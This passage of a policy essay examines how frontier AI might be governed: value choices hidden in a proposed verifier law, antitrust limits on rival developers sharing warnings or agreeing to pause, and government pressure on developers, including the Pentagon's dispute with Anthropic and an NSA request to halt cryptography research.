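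This reply is persuasive when everyone agrees on what a good result is. Nobody wants a test that misses a working cyberweapon, so the most accurate tester has a strong claim to do the testing. The reply is weaker when people disagree about the aim. One person may accept a small chance of disaster for faster medical research, while another may not. Comparing the results of two verifiers won't show which person is right, because the two people would score the same results differently. Philosophers who demand a public author therefore have a stronger case about the choice of goals than about the choice of tests.

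### What makes a catastrophic risk acceptable

The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to assess whether developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the U.S. House bill, this means that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its danger. American courts would probably accept so broad a standard. They require only that a statute provide an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever applies it, and they have upheld a law that required an official to set "fair and equitable" prices. Applying the FRONTIER Act's standard takes judgment as well as calculation, so the same measurements can lead to different verdicts.

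Suppose experts agree that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping someone cause an epidemic that kills a million people, which is an expected 1,000 deaths a year. They also agree that the model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, including $9 billion in profit for the developer. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it decides which safety measures are worth their cost, and suppose all the verifiers use that figure.

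- A verifier that counts every benefit and every expected death equally compares $20 billion with $13 billion and approves the model.
- A verifier that gives double weight to deaths in a single catastrophe, because a society may never recover from one, compares $20 billion with $26 billion and rejects it.
- A verifier that leaves out the developer's profit, because the people at risk don't receive it, compares $11 billion with $13 billion and also rejects it.

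None of them has made a scientific mistake. If Larkfield may choose its verifier, it will choose the one that counts everything equally.

The definition compares a model's total benefits with its total danger, regardless of whether a further safeguard would be worth its cost. This also looks like a choice of values, since someone who thinks companies should take every reasonable precaution would write a different test. Suppose Larkfield could remove nine-tenths of the danger for $100 million a year, which on the figures above would prevent expected harm worth $11.7 billion. On a literal reading, Larkfield still wouldn't need the safeguard, because the first verifier has already found that the benefits outweigh the danger.

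The bill lets each verifier make these choices in its plan, which the Under Secretary of Commerce approves or rejects. This satisfies the American doctrine, but it is a poor way to make the choices. The Under Secretary might approve two plans that conflict on whose benefits count, and citizens would have to read the technical plans to find out.

The separate questions could go to different people.

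| Question | What kind of judgement it requires | Who should answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the model to help someone kill many people? | Mostly technical | The verifier, with another team checking its work |
| Does the developer's profit count as a benefit? | A value judgement | Congress |
| Is one catastrophe worse than the same number of separate deaths? | A value judgement | Congress |
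| Does a danger count if other models already provide the same help? | Both | Congress sets the rule, and the verifier compares the models |
| How much evidence is enough to call a model safe? | Both | The Under Secretary, after public comment |

The last question shows why officials can't decide the values and leave the facts to engineers. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they should require depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, a model that succeeds at a virus design test 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. A tester who stops after 300 failures has decided that this chance of a false all-clear is tolerable. The same chance of error may be tolerable for a program that recommends films but much too high for one that could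 help start an epidemic.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others act on them. Verifiers should do the same as far as possible, giving the Under Secretary a probability range and the main reasons for doubt instead of a pass or fail. They would still have to use judgement in choosing which tests to run and which expert to believe about the likelihood of an event that has never happened. But an official who receives a range can see that there is a choice to make, which a pass or fail would hide.

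Public bodies have set numerical limits on the risk from other dangers, so there is precedent if legislators object that they can't put a number on an acceptable chance of catastrophe. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. Dutch law aims to keep the yearly chance that a flood will kill any given person living behind the dykes to at most 1 in 100,000, and engineers work out how high and strong each dyke has to be to meet that limit. Engineers advised on both figures, but a public body took responsibility for each, so voters who think a figure is wrong know whom to hold accountable.

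A similar figure for AI would be less reliable, because engineers have centuries of flood records but no records of epidemics designed with AI. Congress could still state the largest yearly risk of mass death it is prepared to impose, require affordable safeguards even when the risk is below that level, and make the Under Secretary explain publicly how uncertain estimates count towards the limit. Members of Congress may well prefer the word "acceptable", which lets them vote for safety without specifying a level. Even a precise figure would lack full democratic authority, because an epidemic would also kill people who cannot vote for Congress.

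## Competition law and rules agreed between rival developers

A private body can avoid most constitutional limits by using no public power. AI developers could agree among themselves on tests, release dates and penalties for breaking the agreement. But competition law (antitrust law in America) limits what rivals may agree on, and it is strictest about the agreements that would do most to restrain a reckless developer.

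Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means a court won't consider the companies' reasons. The Justice Department can prosecute, and customers or rivals can sue for three times what they lost.

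In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, a private governance body with its own rules, inspections, tribunals and fines. The Guild wanted to stop the copying of dress designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the Guild audited members' books and fined those who broke the boycott. The Court called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" and held the boycott illegal. The Court would have ruled the same way even if copying designs had been unlawful, because enforcing the law was not the Guild's job.

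### Sharing a warning

Sharing safety information carries the least legal risk. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could endanger the public.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, finds a prompt that gets past its safeguards on explosives and suspects it works on rival models too. If it warns its rivals, they can fix their models, and nobody has to raise prices or delay a product. A court would apply the rule of reason and probably find nothing wrong. In a 2014 policy statement, the antitrust agencies took a similar view of sharing technical information about cyberattacks. The message becomes riskier if Larkfield adds that it won't release its next model until October, because its rivals then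 know they don't need to hurry either.

Ball argues that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share technical safety research directly with each other, so government or a private governance body has to act as an intermediary. An intermediary can remove release plans and prices before passing on a warning. But courts have also ruled that some agreements rivals made through an intermediary were illegal, so using one protects companies only if it withholds their commercial secrets.

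Older safe harbours fit AI badly. In its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asks the agencies to restore one from 1996 as a starting point. It covered surveys of healthcare prices and wages, provided the figures were more than three months old. A warning about an AI model would be nearly useless after three months. ITIF would add safe harbours for other harmless data, such as anonymised or aggregated figures, but the most useful warnings are about a particular model and are shared the same day. A safe harbour for AI should therefore depend on the subject of the information rather than its age, and should let developers share information about flaws but not release plans.

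### Writing a common test

Courts usually apply the rule of reason to safety standards, even though a standard can keep a product off the market. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court said that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make, sell or buy certain products. It accepted that such standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure for setting them keeps biased members from controlling the result.

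The procedure in that case had failed. A private fire-safety association was considering a proposal to allow plastic pipes for wiring in its electrical code. Steel-pipe makers recruited 230 new members to vote against it. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and it argued that it was in effect lobbying government, since many states and cities routinely adopted the code as law. The Court rejected this defence, and Allied Tube had to pay three times the plastic-pipe maker's losses of $3.8 million.

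The steel makers did raise a safety concern about toxic fumes from burning plastic. An AI standards body could face the same mix of commercial and safety motives. Suppose a developer that keeps its model weights secret pays for 150 new members to attend a meeting, and they vote that no open-weight model can meet the standard. Open-weight models may be dangerous, but the vote would be poor evidence of that because a competitor paid for the voters to attend.

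In *Hydrolevel* (1982), the abuse came after a private engineering society had written its standard. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and one of its executives was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee for the relevant part of the boiler code. He and the chairman helped draft a question to the society about devices with a time delay, which a new competitor, Hydrolevel, sold. The chairman then prepared an answer implying that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. The Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done in its name, even though the society gained nothing.

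An AI standards body needs to control who interprets its tests as well as who votes on them. A 2004 statute lets standards bodies avoid triple damages if they notify the antitrust agencies, but it doesn't protect the companies whose employees sit on the committees.

### Agreeing to wait, or to shut someone out

An agreement to slow down is much riskier. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that a coordinated pause has the form of a classic output restriction, since competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it that way would hold it illegal per se.

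Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, examines a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal contract to pause carries the most risk. An option with intermediate risk is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal contract to pause, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

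A pause that companies can quietly abandon won't last, so it needs firm commitments, inspections and penalties. Those features would also prove to a court that the companies had made an agreement.

Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and defended the ban by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI pause, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to advise it before any court had ruled on the question.

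Courts have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rival developers to slow down, because these can raise profits even if they make nobody safer. Suppose four developers each spend $20 billion a year on new models because each fears falling behind. If they agree to release half as often, each might save $8 billion while subscribers keep paying the same price. They would save the same amount whether or not they spent the extra months on safety research.

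The legality of an agreement to exclude a company depends on what the company loses. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a buying cooperative for office-supply shops that had expelled a member without a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion wasn't automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that members needed to compete. By that reasoning, the Forum could probably expel Larkfield for skipping its tests, since Larkfield would lose little more than a seat. If the three largest cloud companies agreed to deny Larkfield computing power, they might well break the law. Each could usually refuse Larkfield on its own, but Larkfield might then find another supplier. Private governance bodies can therefore impose mild penalties fairly freely, but may need government permission for penalties severe enough to stop a company.

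### When a state authorises the agreement

A state can sometimes permit an agreement between rivals, because under "state-action immunity" federal antitrust law doesn't reach restraints that the state itself has chosen to impose. Whether a private company counts as a state actor under the Constitution is a separate question. A company may want immunity from antitrust suits and still insist that it is private.

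The Supreme Court set the test for private parties in *Midcal* (1980). California required wine producers to set resale prices and made wholesalers follow them, but no official checked whether the prices were reasonable. The Court held that the state must both clearly express a policy of limiting competition and actively supervise how private parties carry it out. California's law met only the first requirement.

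*North Carolina Dental Examiners* (2015) extended the supervision requirement to state boards run by people who work in the industry. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters telling beauty salons and others to stop whitening teeth. Most of the complaints that prompted the letters were about low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. The Court denied the board immunity because nobody independent had reviewed the letters.

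These cases suggest what a state would have to do if it let an association of developers delay the release of models that fail the association's tests.

| What a court would ask | Probably not enough | Probably enough |
|---|---|---|
| Did the state choose to limit competition? | The law tells the association to "promote AI safety" | The law lets it delay models that fail specified tests |
| Does an official review the substance? | She checks that the association followed its voting rules | She examines the test results and the case for delay |
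| Can she change the decision? | She can only revoke the association's charter | She can cancel or shorten a particular delay |
| Has she actually decided? | The delay starts if she says nothing for 30 days | The delay starts when she approves it |
| Is she independent of the industry? | She works for a developer | She works for the state |

This test, like the constitutional limits on delegation, requires a public official who can overrule the private body. Connecticut's officials don't approve their verifiers' individual verdicts, so those verdicts would probably not qualify for immunity, though that matters little while certification is voluntary.

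State-action immunity rests on respect for the states as separate governments, so it doesn't automatically extend to a federal scheme. For federal schemes, courts ask whether Congress has exempted the conduct from antitrust law, either expressly or by passing a law that can't work alongside it. In 1963 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the New York Stock Exchange, which federal law required to regulate its members, after it made them cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokers without telling the brokers why. The Court refused partly because no agency had power to review the Exchange's action. In 1975 it exempted the Exchange's fixed commissions, which the SEC could change and had been reviewing. Congress could help an AI association avoid years of litigation by writing the exemption into the law and naming the agency that must approve the association's decisions.

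Informal government approval does not exempt an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could be guilty of fixing prices even if federal employees had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results. These promises raise little antitrust risk because they don't limit what any company sells. If the companies later agreed to delay releases, the president's signature would not protect them from antitrust liability.

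### The September lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs accuse the executives of making an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

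The subscribers have to show more than executives saying similar things. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and companies can act alike without one. An executive who writes that a slowdown would be good has not promised to delay a particular model. Companies may also lobby together for a law that restricts them all, and the subscribers don't object to that or to requests for an exemption. Their case would be much stronger if they found private messages about which company would delay which model, or if all four companies postponed models without each having its own reason.

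The subscribers would also have to show that the agreement caused them a loss, but the damages could be large. If 20 million people each lost $1 a month in value, their total loss over a year would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million. Any one of the companies might have to pay the whole amount, so even a weak claim can make a company's lawyers cautious.

### Exemption, guidance or no change

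In the September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between developers or at least enabled them, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but thought companies could begin without waiting for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because companies can share warnings and design tests under existing law. Amodei's waiver, if it covered only conversations, would not protect an agreement to stop training.

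The response in Washington was mostly hostile. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, giving his personal opinion, that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect themselves from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year, when senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in a version of the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

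The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that weaker measures don't stop private lawsuits. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested modelling one on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. It could cover specified safety work, require companies to report their meetings, and expire unless Congress renewed it. But an exemption broad enough to allow an agreed slowdown would also remove customers' main protection if the companies used safety as a pretext.

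Most of the antitrust experts who responded in November to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel and published the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the arguments than of opinion in the profession. One expert noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing *Professional Engineers*, objected that officials lack both the legal remit and the expertise to trade off competition against safety. That expert still preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can withdraw guidance when new technology makes it outdated.

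American companies have less guidance than they used to. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and were working on new ones in 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, asked that the new guidelines cover AI safety and security. ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, wants favourable treatment for safety standards that are open to everyone. It also wants to restore a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together have no more than 20% of a market. That would hardly help the leading AI developers, the companies that most need to cooperate.

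A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter might persuade a judge that the plan is reasonable, but it doesn't bind state attorneys general or stop customers from suing. Guidance would therefore have given the four companies little protection from the September lawsuit.

Some of the Chamber's experts would leave competition law unchanged. One thought a standards organisation could handle safety concerns under existing law, and another wanted the government to regulate AI directly. Miller, a practising lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Developers have also cooperated without new legal protection, as the Forum's agreement shows,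 although outsiders cannot tell how many projects the developers' lawyers stopped.

The case for leaving competition law unchanged is good for warnings and voluntary tests, and guidance could reassure nervous lawyers about them. It is weak for a slowdown, which nobody could safely organise relying only on a letter from the Justice Department. The Defense Production Act might help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored to meet a threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials would have to decide that advanced AI posed a comparable threat, and the protection would not extend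 to competition law in Europe or elsewhere.

Felstead prefers a statute that requires every frontier developer to stop at specified danger thresholds. Companies that obey such a law have not conspired with one another, so they need no exemption from competition law. Amodei's November plan, which would let government block risky training, avoids the problem in the same way. Either measure would also bind a developer that refused to join a voluntary pause.

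## Informal government pressure on private governance

Officials who want a developer to change a policy can phone the company instead of waiting for Congress. Their government may control the company's exports and buy its products, so a private rule can change because officials wanted it to, without a statute or order that anyone could challenge.

Suppose a private certifier won't approve AI models that pick out faces in a crowd, and an official thinks the rule is wrong. She could try to persuade the certifier with reasons, such as test results showing that the models rarely misidentify people. The certifier loses nothing by disagreeing. She could bargain as a customer by announcing that the police will buy only models not subject to the rule. Or she could coerce the certifier, for example by hinting that tax inspectors will visit if it keeps the rule. Under the earlier distinction between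 threats and offers, the police contract is an offer and the tax inspection is a threat.

### How a court recognises a threat

The leading American case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in 2018, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. She also had real violations to pursue, because some of the insurance the NRA endorsed was illegal in New York. The NRA alleged that in a private meeting she offered to overlook unrelated infractions by Lloyd's, the insurance market, if it stopped insuring gun groups.

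The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to talk others out of dealing with it, but they may not use their power over a third party to punish or suppress the group's speech. A court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action for that purpose. It considers the official's words and tone, whether the official has authority over the listener, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Such a threat is unlawful even if it is phrased as a favour, as Vullo's allegedly was.

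An official who told insurers to drop an AI certifier because of its critical reports would probably fail the test in *Vullo*. But *Vullo* protects speech, and many private safety rules are also terms of business. A developer's essay against autonomous weapons is speech, but a court may treat its refusal to sell its model for use in them as ordinary commercial conduct. The ruling is also a weak deterrent, since an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo, the official who was sued, was immune from damages.

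### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company could not enforce these limits technically or see how the department used its model, Claude.

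That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept those two, according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, and would cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

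Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. He also threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, one from 2011 that covers national security systems and a broader one from 2018 on federal purchasing. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

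### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She accepted that the department, as a contracting party, could choose any AI supplier it liked and could end or refuse a contract. But she held that ordering thousands of other companies to shun a supplier was an exercise of sovereign power, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by acting largely to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. They had also given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

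The government's evidence was weak. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum that Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government later offered no evidence that the company could do so. On 4 March, two days after the memorandum's date, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

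In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it reviewed the case. On 25 September it ruled for the government (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2 to 1, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no remote switch for Claude, but it shaped the model's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department could not keep using old versions for ever.

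The D.C. Circuit judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2011 law. The rulings are harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was the company's refusal of a contract term. Lin's evidence for retaliation is strong for the February announcements, in which Hegseth denounced Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology. But the department might still have wanted a supplier that imposed fewer conditions, even if Amodei had never given an interview.

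On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in effect, and the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain. Lin's judgment against the wider measures is separate.

### Whose rules should govern a military model

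The government's best argument is that elected politicians decide what surveillance is lawful and when soldiers may use force, while voters can't remove the executives of an AI company that adds its own limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Lin that invoking national security can't end judicial review, but argues that she underestimated the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This worry had some basis. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, although Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection.

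A supplier's terms limit only what the customer may do with that supplier's product. Congress remained free to authorise autonomous weapons, and the department could put another company's model in them. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei had offered to help replace Claude. The democratic argument against such terms would be stronger if only one company made a good enough model, or if every developer imposed the same ban.

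Anthropic's two restrictions should also be judged differently. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, which is largely a technical judgement that the developer is well placed to make. It objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that existing law didn't account for what AI makes possible. That may be true, but Congress should decide how far to limit lawful surveillance. Anthropic could reasonably decline to take part until Congress decided, as long as the government could buy elsewhere.

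Neither argument justifies punishing a supplier for its terms. The agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and military contractors would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even at $2 billion, the penalty for refusing would be 20 times the agreement's annual value. A company that would give up $100 million to keep a safety rule might well abandon it to save $2 billion, and the government would learn nothing about whether the rule was sensible.

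More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers contacted it about the measures, and trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Fathom and Dean Ball, who both want private bodies to govern AI, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in that case, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

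If the majority's reasoning stands, a developer has constitutional protection when it argues for a safety rule but much less when it puts the rule in a contract. This gap in protection is serious because developers' usage policies are among the few private AI rules that bind customers.

### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing agreements are a much milder form of influence. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the predecessor of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar arrangements. The developer gets free testing from security experts and can ignore their advice. In one case, this persuasion worked well because the testers showed the company something it wanted to know. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in one of its AI agents, which the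 company fixed within one business day.

CAISSI can't penalise anyone, but it belongs to the department that administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026. That makes it less comfortable for a developer to refuse testing. A developer might open its models to the testers partly to stay on good terms with the department, even if nobody asked it to.

Officials may also have used testing to do much more than advise developers. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows their release. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and likened this to a secret regulatory regime. He named neither the models nor the powers that officials used, so the developers may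 have seen the test results and agreed. If officials could have blocked the releases anyway, the testing was not really voluntary.

### The NSA's request to stop research

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies and Google then paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News. Two anonymous sources said that Google's work had stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

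In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards against new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, which sounds like polite disagreement with the request. However, OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct such research.

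The request may well have been sensible, because banks and hospitals need time to replace weak encryption, and a thief who copied the research could attack them first. But one source said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since nobody can keep "a monopoly over math".

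It is hard to tell from the *Vullo* considerations whether the request was persuasion or coercion. Nobody has published its wording or reported a threat. The NSA doesn't license AI companies, but its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order, and other parts of the government had shown what they could do to Anthropic. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, as saying it was critical that the companies act responsibly, as they had committed to do in the "White House Accord". He apparently meant the voluntary accord of September. Clayton was using a general promise as a reason to cooperate on a particular matter, which is still persuasion unless a penalty is attached.

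| Government action | Cost of refusing | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI asks to test a model | The testers' findings and perhaps some goodwill | Persuasion |
| The NSA asks companies to pause research | None reported | Persuasion, possibly with an unspoken threat |
| The Pentagon asks for "all lawful uses" in a contract | The contract | Bargaining as a customer |
| Hegseth sets a deadline on 24 February | Designation as a risk, or compulsory supply | Threat |
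| Hegseth bans military contractors from dealing with Anthropic | Business with every company that supplies the military | Punishment, and a warning to other developers |

The NSA could soon go beyond a request. Reuters' sources said the agency was considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at significant findings. Foreign researchers might then lose access to their own work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

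### Written orders, courts and Congress

If officials had to put every request to a company in writing, it would be easier to tell persuasion from a threat. A one-page note could say what the official wanted and for how long, and either name the law that required the company to comply or state that refusing carried no penalty. In an emergency, the official could phone first and send the note within three days. The NSA could classify its notes. An official who only meant to persuade would lose almost nothing by doing this, and a company that later suffered for refusing could use the note as evidence.

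In February, Hegseth announced on social media that contractors were banned from dealing with Anthropic, and law firms were soon advising clients to reconsider their ties with the company. Requiring officials to name the law behind such an instruction would have helped, since nobody could have named one for this ban. A legal rule can't stop an official from posting, but it could allow contractors to ignore any such instruction until they receive a signed order.

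Written reasons can also be empty. The 2011 law let Hegseth exclude a company only if less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available, and he wrote that they weren't. Lin found nothing in the record to show that the department had considered any. Hegseth also had to explain the alternatives to congressional committees, but his letters to them didn't describe any. Disclosure to legislators works only if they read the letters and demand better ones. It may still be the best safeguard available for the NSA's requests, because members of the intelligence committees can see classified material that the public can't.

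Courts are better at forcing officials to give real reasons, and Judge Lin acted within four weeks. But courts can act only when someone sues, and companies that give in rarely do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have little reason to fight the NSA over a pause they can tolerate. A foreign cryptographer who loses access to a tool would struggle to identify a government decision to challenge. Congress could address this by requiring the NSA to report each request still in force after 30 days, along with any company that refused and what then happened to it.

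### The FRONTIER Act's exclusive route

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would create licensed verifiers, contains a safeguard against improvised orders. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. An official who feared an AI-designed epidemic, for example, would have to follow that procedure, including its requirements for written findings, hearings and time limits.

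The clause would not affect most of the pressure described here. Hegseth relied on procurement law and said nothing about an imminent catastrophe. The June order against Anthropic's models cited national security and used export control. An official could do the same again, and a judge would have to decide whether to accept the stated ground or ask whether catastrophic risk was the real one. If courts always accepted the stated ground, the clause would restrain only officials who admitted they were acting on catastrophic risk.

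A request that a company accepts probably isn't a restriction by a federal actor, so the NSA could keep asking for pauses. Because the clause protects models, it doesn't obviously cover a rule about who may work on cryptography or who sees the results first. It also doesn't cover state officials, although Vullo was one.

Congress could close part of the gap by forbidding federal officials from penalising a developer for declining a voluntary request. It could also specify that a supplier's openly stated terms are not in themselves a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon would still need protection from contractors whose products depend on a model with unwelcome restrictions. It could require contractors to deliver products that it may use for every lawful purpose, without restricting whom else they do business with.

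The bill would also give officials a new way to apply pressure, because they could revoke a verifier's licence. If a verifier was about to fail a model from a company the administration favoured, an official could mention in passing that its licence was under review. The verifier would understand the threat, much as Lloyd's allegedly did, and pass the model, and the public would know only that the model had passed. Officials would run a greater risk in applying this pressure if verifiers had to publish any contact with them about a pending assessment, after a delay if the matter is classified.
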